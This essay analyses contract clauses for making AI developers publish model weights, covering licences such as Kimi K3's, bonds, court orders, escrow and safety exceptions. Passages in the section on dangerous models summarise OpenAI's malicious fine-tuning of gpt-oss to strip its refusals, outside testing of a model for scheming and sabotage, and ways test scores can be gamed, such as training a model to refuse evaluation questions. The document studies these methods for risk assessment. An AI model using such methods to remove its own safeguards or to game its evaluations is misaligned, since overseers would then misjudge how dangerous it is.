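Weights are useless without the tokenizer (the file that converts text into numbers for the model), the settings that describe the network's layers, and code to run it. Naming an open licence doesn't oblige the developer to release these files. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW, a licence written for AI models, can cover weights, code, data and documentation, but PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* explains that the licence applies only to what the developer chooses to distribute.

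The clause should also specify the precision of the published weights. Developers often round weights to save memory, and heavy rounding can make a model worse. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, which is about 4.5 bits per weight. A common training format uses 16 bits. Moonshot may well run the model in the same compact form, but another developer could keep the precise weights for its paying customers and publish a rounded copy. The clause could prevent this by requiring the developer to publish the weights at the precision it uses itself.

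### When publication is due, and who decides

If the contract requires publication when training ends, the developer can keep training slowly and never declare the model finished. If it requires publication at commercial launch, the developer can call its product a preview or use the model only inside the company. A fixed date is harder to avoid. The contract can combine a date with an event by requiring publication 30 days after anyone first uses the model commercially or on 31 March, whichever comes first.

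Some funders want the weights only if the model is good. But if the developer has to publish only once the model reaches a certain score, a developer that wants to keep the model closed has an incentive to aim for a slightly lower one, for example by testing the model with poor instructions or without its usual software tools. Paying a bonus for a high score reverses that incentive, so performance is a safer condition for a bonus than for the duty to publish. In both cases, somebody other than the developer should run the tests, on the same file that the public will get.

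### What Kimi K3's licence changed

Moonshot published the Kimi K3 weights on time, but with a condition that its earlier models did not have. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, which Willison quotes, was the permissive MIT licence with one added requirement. Any product that used the model and had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2".

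According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, the new licence keeps the display rule and adds another for "Model as a Service" businesses, which let outsiders send requests to a model or fine-tune it with meaningful control over the inputs. These businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates together earn more than $20 million over any 12 months, including revenue unrelated to K3. Purely internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

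Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. If a cloud company supplied the computing power for a model in return for open weights, it would still need the developer's permission to sell access to the model under a licence like this. The company would have little ground for complaint if its contract required the developer only to publish the weights.

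The licence may also affect whether customers can lawfully get the model. According to Interconnected, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, argues that American courts might not let the government ban the use of openly downloadable weights, because the download could count as an exempt transfer of information. A commercial agreement with a Chinese company is much easier to ban. The K3 licence pushes American hosting companies into such agreements, so sanctions on Moonshot could cut off hosting that a permissive licence might have protected.

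Moonshot had made no contract with the public about K3's licence, and it needed revenue. A provider that wants to avoid the same surprise should name the licence and its version number in the agreement and forbid extra terms. Specifying only "an open-source licence" is too vague. One suitable choice is OpenMDW-1.1, which the Linux Foundation (2026) released in May and which Nvidia has said it will use for its future Nemotron models.

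### Who can sue

The provider can sue because it signed the contract, but it may not want to, since it has already supplied the machines and the developer may be a good customer. If it does sue, it could settle for money, which would not help the people who were waiting for the weights.

Those people usually can't sue. English law lets a contract give an outsider the right to enforce it. American courts ask whether the parties meant to benefit the outsider, and they are reluctant to find that a government contract gives rights to members of the public. A release clause can avoid this problem by naming a foundation or users' association that may enforce it. The clause should also require that organisation's consent to any change, because otherwise the developer and the provider can agree to cancel the duty.

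### What breaking the clause costs

The table applies five remedies to the developer from the earlier example. Publishing is worth $20 million to the developer, its reputation is worth $30 million, and keeping the model closed turns out to be worth $90 million, so it needs at least $40 million more at stake before it will publish.

| Remedy | What the provider has to prove | Does the developer publish? |
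|---|---|---|
| Damages | That it lost money, and how much | Probably not |
| Agreed sum or bond of 50 | That the weights are late | Yes |
| Repayment of a grant of 40 | That the weights are late | Yes, but only just |
| Final payment of 40, due on publication | Nothing, since the developer has to claim the money | Yes, but only just |
| Court order to publish | That the clause is clear and money is not enough | Only once the order takes effect |

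Damages are the default remedy, but they suit this kind of promise badly. Courts normally measure them by what the victim lost, not by what the other side gained. A provider that charged the market price for its machines has lost nothing. A public funder that wanted to help thousands of companies and researchers can't easily show how much any of them would have earned.

An agreed sum avoids that argument, but it may be unenforceable under the rule against penalties. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, English courts have applied a somewhat more lenient test, asking whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. A bond large enough to make the developer publish may be many times the provider's loss. If the provider would lose 30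 and the bond is 250, a court might refuse to let the provider keep the money.

Payment on delivery largely avoids this problem, because the funder does not owe the last instalment until the weights are public. Alternatively, the contract can let the developer choose between publishing the weights and paying 250 for the right to keep them closed. Some courts treat that payment as a price rather than a penalty, though they look at the substance of the deal. A funder that agrees to such a contract accepts that it may get money instead of weights.

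Requiring a developer to repay a grant is a weak safeguard because the developer may already have spent the money. Staged payment works better for cash than for computing time, because the provider has to supply nearly all of the computing before there is anything to publish. A funder could therefore provide the computing time first and hold back a cash prize until the weights are published.

The wording of a bond matters almost as much as its size. A bank can promise to pay as soon as it receives a specified document, such as a statement from a named tester that the weights were not available on the due date. The provider then gets the money before any lawsuit. The bank's guarantee must last beyond the due date, because one that expires on 31 March is worthless if nobody can declare the weights late until 1 April.

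The bond should also pay out in steps, because a developer that loses all of it on the first day of delay has no further financial reason to publish. If a bond of 250 pays out 25 for each week of delay, a developer that is two weeks late loses 50 and still has 200 at stake.

### Asking a court to order publication

Of these remedies, only a court order could make the developer publish the weights. Courts order people to keep a promise mainly when money would be a poor substitute, so the difficulty of calculating damages helps the provider argue for an order.

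Courts are reluctant to make orders that they would have to keep supervising. In 1997 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, refused to make a supermarket company keep a loss-making shop open, although its lease required it to. Lord Hoffmann distinguished orders to carry on an activity from orders to achieve a result, which a court can check once. Uploading a finished model's weights is a result in this sense, but a court would be very unlikely to order a developer to finish a half-trained model, because that is an activity.

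An appeal court could not undo publication, so a judge would probably let the developer delay it until the developer had lost its last appeal. That could take years, and by then the weights would be worth little. The judge may also worry about harm to people outside the case, especially if the developer argues that the model is dangerous. This is one reason for the contract to deal with safety exceptions separately.

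A provider could more easily get an early order that forbids the developer to delete the weights. Such an order would burden the developer little and keep a later order to publish possible. The provider's best chance of winning that later order is a clause so specific that the judge only has to compare a list of files with what is on a website.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright largely does not protect model weights. Copyright covers creative expression, and a court could regard weights as purely functional, since they are in effect the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs. If so, it is unclear what a developer is licensing when it attaches conditions to them. A contract might still bind the person who accepted it, but copyright law may override some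 contracts that try to create rights similar to copyright.

Few courts have had reason to decide whether such licence terms are valid. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought money or a court order to enforce the terms. A licence of doubtful validity can still deprive customers of the choice of hosts they expected, because large hosting companies don't want to be the test case. Interconnected reports that Moonshot has been getting the agreements it asks for.

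The doubt also affects what a provider should ask for. Permission to copy a book is valuable because anybody can buy the text. A developer controls unpublished weights mainly by keeping them secret, so a licence to use them is useless to someone who doesn't have the file. The clause must therefore require the developer to make the file available. It should also stop the developer from using any other legal right, such as a patent or trade secret, against people who download it.

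### What public programmes got for their computing time

The Large AI Grand Challenge, an EU competition, shared 8 million hours of chip time among four start-ups in an early test of exchanging computing time for openness. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* says that 94 start-ups and small companies completed applications. Each winner had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters within a year. LUMI's announcement says only that the winners were "expected" to release their models or publish their findings, but CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* says they "will have to" do one or the other. Both also call for an "open-source" licence that allows only non-commercial use, which contradicts the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

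One winner, the Latvian company Tilde, went further than it was required to. It used 2 million hours on LUMI to train TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter base model for European languages, in just over a year. It released the model in September 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use, according to its model page (Tilde, 2025). Tilde sells specialised language services, so a free base model may help its business.

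Dragon LLM, a French winner formerly called Lingua Custodia, published much less. The Agile Brand Guide's *Dragon LLM announces the launch of new AI architecture* describes a public demonstration model with 3.6 billion parameters, about an eighth of the minimum, and says larger versions would follow. This may still have satisfied the rules, since publishing research findings was enough, and the European Commission presented the new design as a success for European computing.

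The EU dropped the research alternative for the successor competition, which the EUROPA consortium won in June 2026, and asked for open weights. The European Commission expected the models to be "widely available to public authorities, scientific communities and businesses across Europe". A developer could try to meet that expectation with a licence limited to Europe, though the grant agreement may be stricter than the announcements. The model is not due until about the middle of 2027.

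South Korea has made openness a criterion in a contest that continues after the first award. In July 2025, 15 groups applied to its Independent AI Foundation Model Project, which had a budget of 200 billion won for that year. The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development* reports that the government planned to judge openness as well as performance. The government chose five teams in August and, according to the same newspaper's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, gave credit for proposed licences that let other companies use the models commercially. Three teams were to get either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s. The other two, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, got none at first because they were renting chips to the project.

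The government planned to eliminate a team every six months, so a team that disappointed it could lose its next allocation of chips. Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source* reports that Upstage, one of the teams, released the 102-billion-parameter Solar Open. LG AI Research followed its first model, which had 236 billion parameters, with a 750-billion-parameter one on 31 July 2026 and moved to the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows unrestricted commercial use. Eighteen days later the government announced that LG, Upstage and SK Telecom would continue.

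It isn't clear that the threat of elimination caused these releases. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026) gives the marks as 40 for benchmarks, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions, with none specifically for openness. The companies also had commercial reasons to attract users abroad. And the threat works only while another round is coming, but the government intends to choose the two final teams in 2027. Money Today (2026) reports that the government is already considering a major restructuring because Korean models remain well behind the best ones.

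According to Financial News' *Five K-LLM teams release AI training data for free* (2026), the South Korean government is also publishing 29 data sets, with 1.56 trillion tokens in total, that the five original teams built. Those teams include Naver Cloud and NC AI, which the government dropped from the contest in January. The release is a useful precedent for weights, because a funder with its own copy of what it paid for doesn't depend on a former grantee's goodwill.

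The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission has also given developers subsidised chips. In April 2025 it selected the start-up Sarvam AI to build a large Indian-language model and allotted the company 4,096 H100s for six months. Sarvam has since published weights, but whether the award required this is unconfirmed.

### A licence that opens by itself

Software companies have faced a similar problem when they want to charge for a program now but assure customers that it will be open later. MariaDB, a database company, created the Business Source License for this purpose. A company using the licence publishes its source code on the first day. Anyone may read the code, change it and use it for testing, but may run it in a real business only as far as the company allows. Each version has a "change date", no more than four years after it is first published under the licence, when it automatically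 comes under an open-source licence that the company named at the start.

The change happens automatically, so the company can't prevent it by doing nothing. People already have the code and the permission. A new owner can put later versions under different terms, but not the versions that are already out. HashiCorp, which makes software for managing cloud systems, adopted the licence in 2023. Many users objected to the new restrictions, though they could see when each version would become open.

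The licence can't do the same for weights that have never left the developer, because on the change date the public would gain permission to use a file it doesn't have. The developer could publish the weights at the start and restrict their commercial use for a while, but the restriction would depend on the doubtful copyright that Henderson and Lemley describe, and a competitor running the model on its own machines would be hard to catch. Four years is also far too long for a model. Even with a change date of six months, the developer would have to give up secrecy on the first day, which is what it wanted to postpone.

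### A foundation with the right to publish

The other precedent involves Qt, a toolkit for building windows, menus and buttons. In the 1990s, volunteers built KDE, a free desktop for Linux, on Qt, which belonged to a Norwegian company called Trolltech. They worried that Trolltech or a future owner might stop offering the free edition, so in 1998 KDE and Trolltech set up the KDE Free Qt Foundation. If the company fails to release a new free edition within 12 months, the foundation has the right to publish Qt under a very permissive licence, which would let competitors use it in their own closed products.

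The company and KDE each appoint two members of the foundation's board, and KDE's side prevails in a tie, so the company can't block a decision. The agreement also applies after a takeover or bankruptcy. Qt has since passed to Nokia, then to Digia and then to a separate Qt Company, and the agreement has survived each change with several updates. The foundation has never had to use its right. The threat may not be the reason, but a company has a strong incentive to keep its main product open if closing it would mean losing control of it.

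The agreement did not prevent delay. In 2020 the Qt Company restricted its long-term support releases to paying customers, and a KDE representative on the board reported that the company was considering delaying all free releases by 12 months. The company said it had no such plan. A delay of that length would be an inconvenience for a toolkit, but a language model would lose most of its value in that time.

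Qt's users were also in a much stronger position than people waiting for weights, because they already had the previous version's source code and could have continued developing it themselves. Each new release of Qt is mostly old code, whereas a new training run can produce a far better model that has little in common with the last public one. A foundation with the right to publish that model needs a copy of it, or the keys to one, before a dispute begins. Otherwise it has to ask a court to make the developer hand it over, and is no better off than the provider.

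### A model clause

The following clause uses invented dates and leaves dangerous models to a separate term.

1. This clause covers every model that the developer trains wholly or partly on the provider's machines, and every model that it makes by training one of these further, whatever it calls them.
2. By 31 March 2028, the developer will let anyone download, free of charge, the base model and every version that it has offered to customers or regularly used in its own work. If there is no such version, it will publish its latest checkpoint.
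3. For a year after that date, it will publish each new version within 30 days of first offering or using it.
4. It will include all the files that a competent engineer needs to run the model, at the precision the developer uses itself.
5. The licence will be OpenMDW-1.1 with no extra conditions, and the developer will not use any other legal right to stop people using the files.
6. For each week that an independent tester finds anything missing, the bank will pay the provider a tenth of the bond. Payment does not end the duty to publish.
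7. The foundation named below may enforce this clause, and nobody may change or waive it without the foundation's written consent.

| Attempted evasion | What happens under the clause |
|---|---|
| Publish a weak checkpoint and sell a better one | Breach of term 2 |
| Train the model a little more and rename it | Term 1 still covers it |
| Stop just below a size limit | There is no limit to stop below |
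| Never declare training finished | The date applies anyway |
| Publish a rounded copy, or leave out the tokenizer | Breach of term 4 |
| Add a resale condition like Kimi K3's | Breach of term 5 |
| Pay the provider to forget the bond | The foundation can refuse |
| Use the best version secretly | A breach, but hard to detect |
| Hold back the best post-training for a year | Allowed |
| Train the valuable model on other machines | Allowed, if it is a separate model |

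The last of these gaps is the most serious. A developer could use the free machines for experiments and a modest model, publish that model on time, and apply what it learned to a closed model trained elsewhere. The provider can reduce this risk by requiring that most of the computing time go into one large run, but it can't eliminate the risk, because the developer's engineers will remember what worked. The provider can roughly check compliance from its own usage records.

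## When a promised model turns out to be dangerous

A release clause with no exceptions can require a developer to publish a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A broad safety exception lets the developer withhold any model it would rather sell. The parties have to choose the wording before training, when nobody fully knows what the model will be able to do, and they cannot undo publication.

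Dangerous abilities can appear late in a model's development. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, made GLM-5.3 by giving its predecessor more post-training. It wanted a better coding agent and deliberately trained the model to find security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai did not intend such a large increase in the model's ability to exploit them. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%.

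### How a bond can encourage a harmful release

In the earlier inequality, a developer publishes if O + R + B is at least C, where O is the value to it of publishing, R its reputation, B the bond and C the value of keeping the model closed. Now suppose that publishing would do harm worth H to other people, and that the developer bears a share s of it through lawsuits, lost customers or a bad conscience. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a similar share to describe a laboratory's private incentives. The developer then publishes if

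O + R + B − sH ≥ C

If O is $20 million, R is $30 million, C is $40 million, s is 10%, and the closed model does no harm, a developer without a bond withholds the weights once H exceeds $100 million. With a $250 million bond, it withholds them only once H exceeds $2.6 billion. A bond large enough to secure publication of the most valuable models therefore also makes the developer more willing to publish dangerous ones.

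An exception that the developer judges for itself has the opposite fault. If the developer can end its duty by calling the model dangerous, and people believe the claim, it keeps both its bond and its reputation. It then publishes only if O is at least C, just as if it had promised nothing. In the earlier example, a bare promise secured two of the four models, but a promise with this exception secures only one, however large the bond.

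### Who decides that a model is too dangerous

The contract could leave the decision to the developer or to an outside evaluator, or make it depend on a fixed test score or on a comparison with models that the public can already download. People can manipulate all of these, either to get the weights published or to keep them from being published.

| What settles the question | How someone could get a safe model withheld | How someone could get a dangerous model published |
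|---|---|---|
| The developer's opinion | The developer says the model is dangerous | The developer skips the harder tests |
| An outside evaluator's opinion | The developer looks for a strict evaluator, or a rival lobbies the evaluator | The developer picks a lenient evaluator or gives it too little access |
| A fixed test score | The developer trains the model on similar tasks until it passes the limit | The developer trains the model to refuse the questions |
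| A comparison with public models | The developer finds one test on which its model leads | Another company publishes a dangerous model first |

In 2025 Meta cited "novel safety concerns" when it suggested it might keep its most capable models closed, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Meta may have meant it, but a company that only wanted to charge for its best models could have said the same.

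An outside evaluator has less to gain from a wrong answer, but it may be too strict, because people will blame it if it approves a model that does harm and hardly anyone will notice if it blocks a harmless one. A developer that can choose among evaluators can also keep asking until one gives the answer it wants. If each evaluator independently has a 10% chance of wrongly finding a safe model dangerous, a developer that asks three has a 27% chance of getting at least one such finding. The contract should therefore name the evaluator before training.

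Government testers have shown they can work quickly. The UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 in the eleven days between its launch and the release of its weights, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. But K3 did not manage to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so 20 times on average.

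The contract has to say which finding is enough to justify withholding the weights, because a developer that wanted to withhold K3 could have cited the network attack, and a funder that wanted the weights could have cited ExploitBench. The contract may also have to provide for a private evaluator, because the US government's voluntary review reportedly exempts American companies' open-weight models (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

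A fixed score leaves less to opinion, but the choice of test can then decide whether the developer must publish. Suppose a clause had let Z.ai withhold GLM-5.3 if the model outscored every closed model. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in Z.ai's own tests, just ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. Z.ai could have withheld the weights based on that result. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored far below Mythos 5's 78.0%, so Z.ai would have had to publish them.

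The score also depends on the test conditions. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page, the company allowed up to 300 rounds of interaction for ExploitBench, blocked most websites and combined what the model achieved over three "revisions" of each task. If a clause specifies only a test and a number, whoever runs the test can change the score by changing these settings.

A clause can compare the model with public ones to measure the risk that publication would add, often called the marginal risk. The developer may then withhold the model only while it is more dangerous than anything the public can download, and must publish it once open models match it. The rising threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule worked in a similar way. The wait should end, because the developer can't easily stop other companies from catching up. For cyber skills, UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed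 ones by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how long the wait might last.

But a funder that paid for the best open-weight model would then get it only when it was no longer the best. If all the leading open-weight developers had the same clause, they could also all wait for one another to publish first. A deadline would end the wait, but it would force one of them to publish a model that might be dangerous.

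Small increases in risk can also add up over successive releases, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. If each developer may publish a model up to 5% more capable than the best public one, ten releases can raise the capability of the best public model by 63%, though no single release looks alarming. An absolute limit would prevent this, but the parties would again have to agree on a test and a score.

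### What three assessments would have required

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who could train an existing model further but could not build one from scratch. They started from a nearly finished checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b and rewarded it for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser and, separately, to solve 264 hacking puzzles.

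On a test of knowledge about creating biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts' score, so a clause based on the ordinary model's score would have been useless. The altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and lower on the other three. The hacking training barely helped, and no version could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of danger, and these test results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

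Given these results, OpenAI would have had to publish under a contract that let it withhold only a model that reached "High". A contract that required a strict comparison with public models might have excused it from publishing. On a troubleshooting test that OpenAI had newly written, gpt-oss clearly beat the open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Wallace and colleagues note that they did not give those models the same harmful training, so the comparison underestimated what an attacker could do with the rival models. OpenAI did not use either point as an excuse, but a developer that wanted to keep its model closed could write a test that favored its case and compare its own altered model with unaltered rivals.

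Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that Thinking Machines, an American company, had promised to release the weights of Inkling-Small "after testing". It released them by the end of the month. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company assessed this model and the larger Inkling. Its own tests covered weapons, hacking and general misuse, as well as harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI, for example, checked whether it would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research tested it for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

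Under a clause based on comparison, that conclusion would have required Thinking Machines to publish the weights. A bad result would have been harder to deal with, because the company had not yet written its "stop conditions", the findings that would lead it to withhold a model. A contract that required only "testing" would therefore have left the decision to the company. Its argument that similar weights were already public also depended on Inkling being behind the frontier, so a developer that had promised a leading model could not have said the same.

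Another scheme is meant for any developer of advanced open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. They advise developers to attack their own models as OpenAI did, compare the results with existing models, and test again after any material change. They also want stricter limits for open weights than for closed models, because the developer cannot monitor or block users after release. Each model then falls into one of three zones:

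| Zone | What the developer should do | What a contract would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Green: risk broadly acceptable, even after tampering | Publish the weights | Nothing |
| Yellow: tolerable with safeguards | Stage or restrict the release | When the restrictions end |
| Red: unacceptable | Suspend the release and evaluate again | Who re-evaluates, how often, and what happens to the bond |

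A developer bound to publish could easily stay in the yellow zone. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement of the model's abilities, its likely users, the setting and society's defences, rather than a separate test for each. This approach may be sensible for a careful developer, but a bank deciding whether to pay out a bond could not apply it. A model could also change zones over time because defences improve.

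### Delay and staged release

A developer that delays publication can still keep its promise. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights. Z.ai published the weights afterwards. If a contract had set a due date within those two weeks, Z.ai would have needed a term that allowed the delay.

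Two weeks may not achieve much. Commey models a period in which selected defenders have the model before the public does. It succeeds if they put protections in place before publication and before capable attackers get a similar model elsewhere. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the period lasts τ years, the chance of success is

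μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, so attackers need about a year on average. If defenders need three months (μ = 4), a two-week delay succeeds 14% of the time and a three-month delay 57%. Both λ and μ are assumptions rather than measurements, but they suggest that a short delay works only if the defenders are ready to start at once.

A long delay can hurt defenders too. In Commey's baseline, ordinary defenders need about 1.4 years to find a substitute, longer than capable attackers need. After a year of withholding, about 61% of capable attackers would have one, compared with 50% of ordinary defenders. Commey does not conclude that publishing is better, because most amateur attackers would still have no substitute and publication would help them a great deal. Commey also assumes that the laboratory can commit to its announced timing, which is the purpose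 of a release clause.

Staged release extends the same idea. Thinking Machines would start with API access for a few users, widen it to the public with monitoring, then offer fine-tuning on its own machines. It might later publish the weights, but it does not promise to. Because it sells hosted fine-tuning, it could benefit commercially from stopping there.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose in *Beyond the Binary* that a model's openness should match its demonstrated safety. For riskier models, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as researchers apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Others would work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not reveal the weights. They accept that some models may never be safe enough to open. A funder could agree to this restricted access as a substitute for publication, but this should be written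 into the contract. Otherwise the developer can claim that 50 approved downloads count as a release.

### What withholding should cost

The simplest arrangement lets the developer forfeit its bond instead of publishing. Nobody has to judge whether the danger is real, and the developer has a reason to avoid creating it, for instance by removing hazardous material from the training data. The evidence on such filtering is mixed. Tse and colleagues consider it one of the most durable defences, but OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

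If a developer withholds the weights because it has discovered a real danger, it loses as much as if it had withheld them out of greed. With a bond of 250 at stake, its managers will be tempted to decide that the model is safe.

A payment linked to earnings would penalize honest developers less. Suppose a developer that invokes the safety exception keeps its bond and its reputation but hands over everything it earns from the closed model. It then earns nothing by withholding and the usual 20 by publishing a safe model, so it has no reason to lie, even when C is 300. If the model is dangerous and the developer bears 10% of the harm, it withholds once the harm exceeds $200 million, compared with $2.6 billion under the large bond.

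In practice the developer could hide some of the earnings, for example by using the model inside the company or bundling it with other products. If the payment captured only 80% of C, a developer with a model worth 300 would keep 60 by calling it dangerous, and would prefer to do so. The contract would still need an outside evaluator, but the payment would give the developer less reason to mislead the evaluator.

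### What to do when the tests leave doubt

The wider dispute about open weights affects what the contract should say when the evidence is unclear. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter of 24 July that more than 270 organisations, including the cloud company CoreWeave, had signed by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined within days and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They do not promise to publish any model themselves.

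Anthropic replied that it had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. It wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It fears that someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing a defence would take years. Anthropic sells closed models and could gain from limits on open ones, though it says protection from competition has never been its goal.

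The AI Frontiers commentary opposes holding open models behind the frontier as a precaution, because everyone would then depend on a few companies for the best AI. It favors allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only on good evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. The commentary said in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That is no longer a safe assumption for hacking, since Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The argument that those who want restrictions should have to justify them doesn't depend on that assumption.

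Anthropic and AI Frontiers could both accept outside testing before release. Agreeing on what to do if the results are inconclusive is harder. AI Frontiers would have the developer publish the weights, whereas Özcan and colleagues would do so only with credible evidence that people can control the risks. A contract could treat the two main dangers, cyberattacks and biological weapons, differently. A short delay is useful against cyberattacks because software companies can fix many flaws within weeks, but it would achieve little against a new biological weapon.

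The model clause in the previous section could deal with dangerous models by adding these terms:

8. The developer may withhold a version only while a finding of danger by the evaluator named below is in force. The evaluator will test a copy trained to comply with harmful requests and compare it with public models trained in the same way.
9. A finding about cyberattacks lasts 60 days, and the evaluator may renew it twice. A finding about biological or chemical weapons lasts until the evaluator withdraws it, and the evaluator will review it every six months.
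10. While a finding is in force, the developer will give vetted defenders free access and pay its earnings from the model to a charity named below. The bond stays in place, but term 6 does not apply.
11. If the evaluator has made no finding by the due date, the developer will publish.

Under term 9, the developer must publish the model after 180 days even if it is still good at hacking. The parties would be betting that defenders had used the time well and that other open-weight models had largely caught up. Özcan and colleagues would probably reverse term 11, so that the developer had to wait for the evaluator's approval before publishing.

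## Escrow of weights and keys

A developer with the only copy of its weights can ignore a release clause for as long as it is willing to pay or fight in court. Under escrow, the developer gives up sole control by giving a third party a copy of the weights, or of the keys to them, with instructions to publish when a trigger occurs.

A bond has to outweigh the value of keeping the model closed, which nobody knows before training. Escrow works whether that value is $10 million or $1 billion, because the developer no longer decides whether to publish. It also ties up no money, which in the earlier example would save the developer the $37.5 million cost of tying up a $250 million bond. The developer would still lose $72.5 million on average by giving up the option to stay closed, and would have to pay an escrow agent.

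### Escrow in the software trade

A customer that licenses specialised software usually gets a program it can run but not the source code a programmer would need to repair it. Raymond, in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, compares the program to a restaurant meal and the source code to the recipe. In a source-code escrow, the vendor deposits the code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the vendor fails in some agreed way. The customer must keep the code confidential and may use it only to maintain the software.

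Escode's *Please Release my Escrow* (2021), a post by a commercial escrow agent, lists three standard triggers for release: breach of the licence agreement, failure to carry on business as usual, and bankruptcy. The parties change these terms in almost every agreement that Escode's lawyers review. Morgan Lewis (2014), a law firm, finds that parties argue about release events more than most other terms. The top three reasons for Escode's releases in 2018 were lack of support, bankruptcy and a joint instruction from both sides. Escode doesn't give the number of releases, and there seems to be no public figure.

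*Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009), a press release from another escrow agent, Iron Mountain, reports that 66% of deposits were incomplete and that 92% needed further input from programmers. Iron Mountain's undated *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that 76% of deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete and that 38% of verified deposits had no configuration or build instructions. These figures could be too high for deposits in general, because Iron Mountain was selling verification and customers may have sent in the deposits they already doubted. But even at half the reported rates, about a third of deposits would be incomplete.

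For a fee, Iron Mountain offered four checks, each more thorough than the one before: listing the files, building the program from them, comparing the result with the program the customer was running, and testing whether everything worked.

Escrow agents also avoid taking sides, so an objection from the vendor is usually enough to stop a release until a court orders it, according to the textbook chapter *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* (Contreras, 2022). Heather Meeker, a licensing lawyer whom Contreras quotes, says that customers want fast arbitration instead, because getting the source code a year after maintenance ended does them little good. Meeker also reports that software escrow has become much rarer. Many technologists doubt its value, and a cloud service is hard to capture in a deposit.

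### The procedure for weights

Weights are in some ways easier to deposit than source code because nobody has to compile them. The table uses the invented dates from the export example.

| Date | What the developer does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June: agreement | Grants a licence that takes effect on publication | Accepts the trigger and the list of permitted objections |
| First day of each month, August to December | Deposits its latest checkpoint | Confirms that the file has arrived and loads |
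| 31 December: end of training | Deposits the final model and everything needed to run it | Runs the model without the developer's help |
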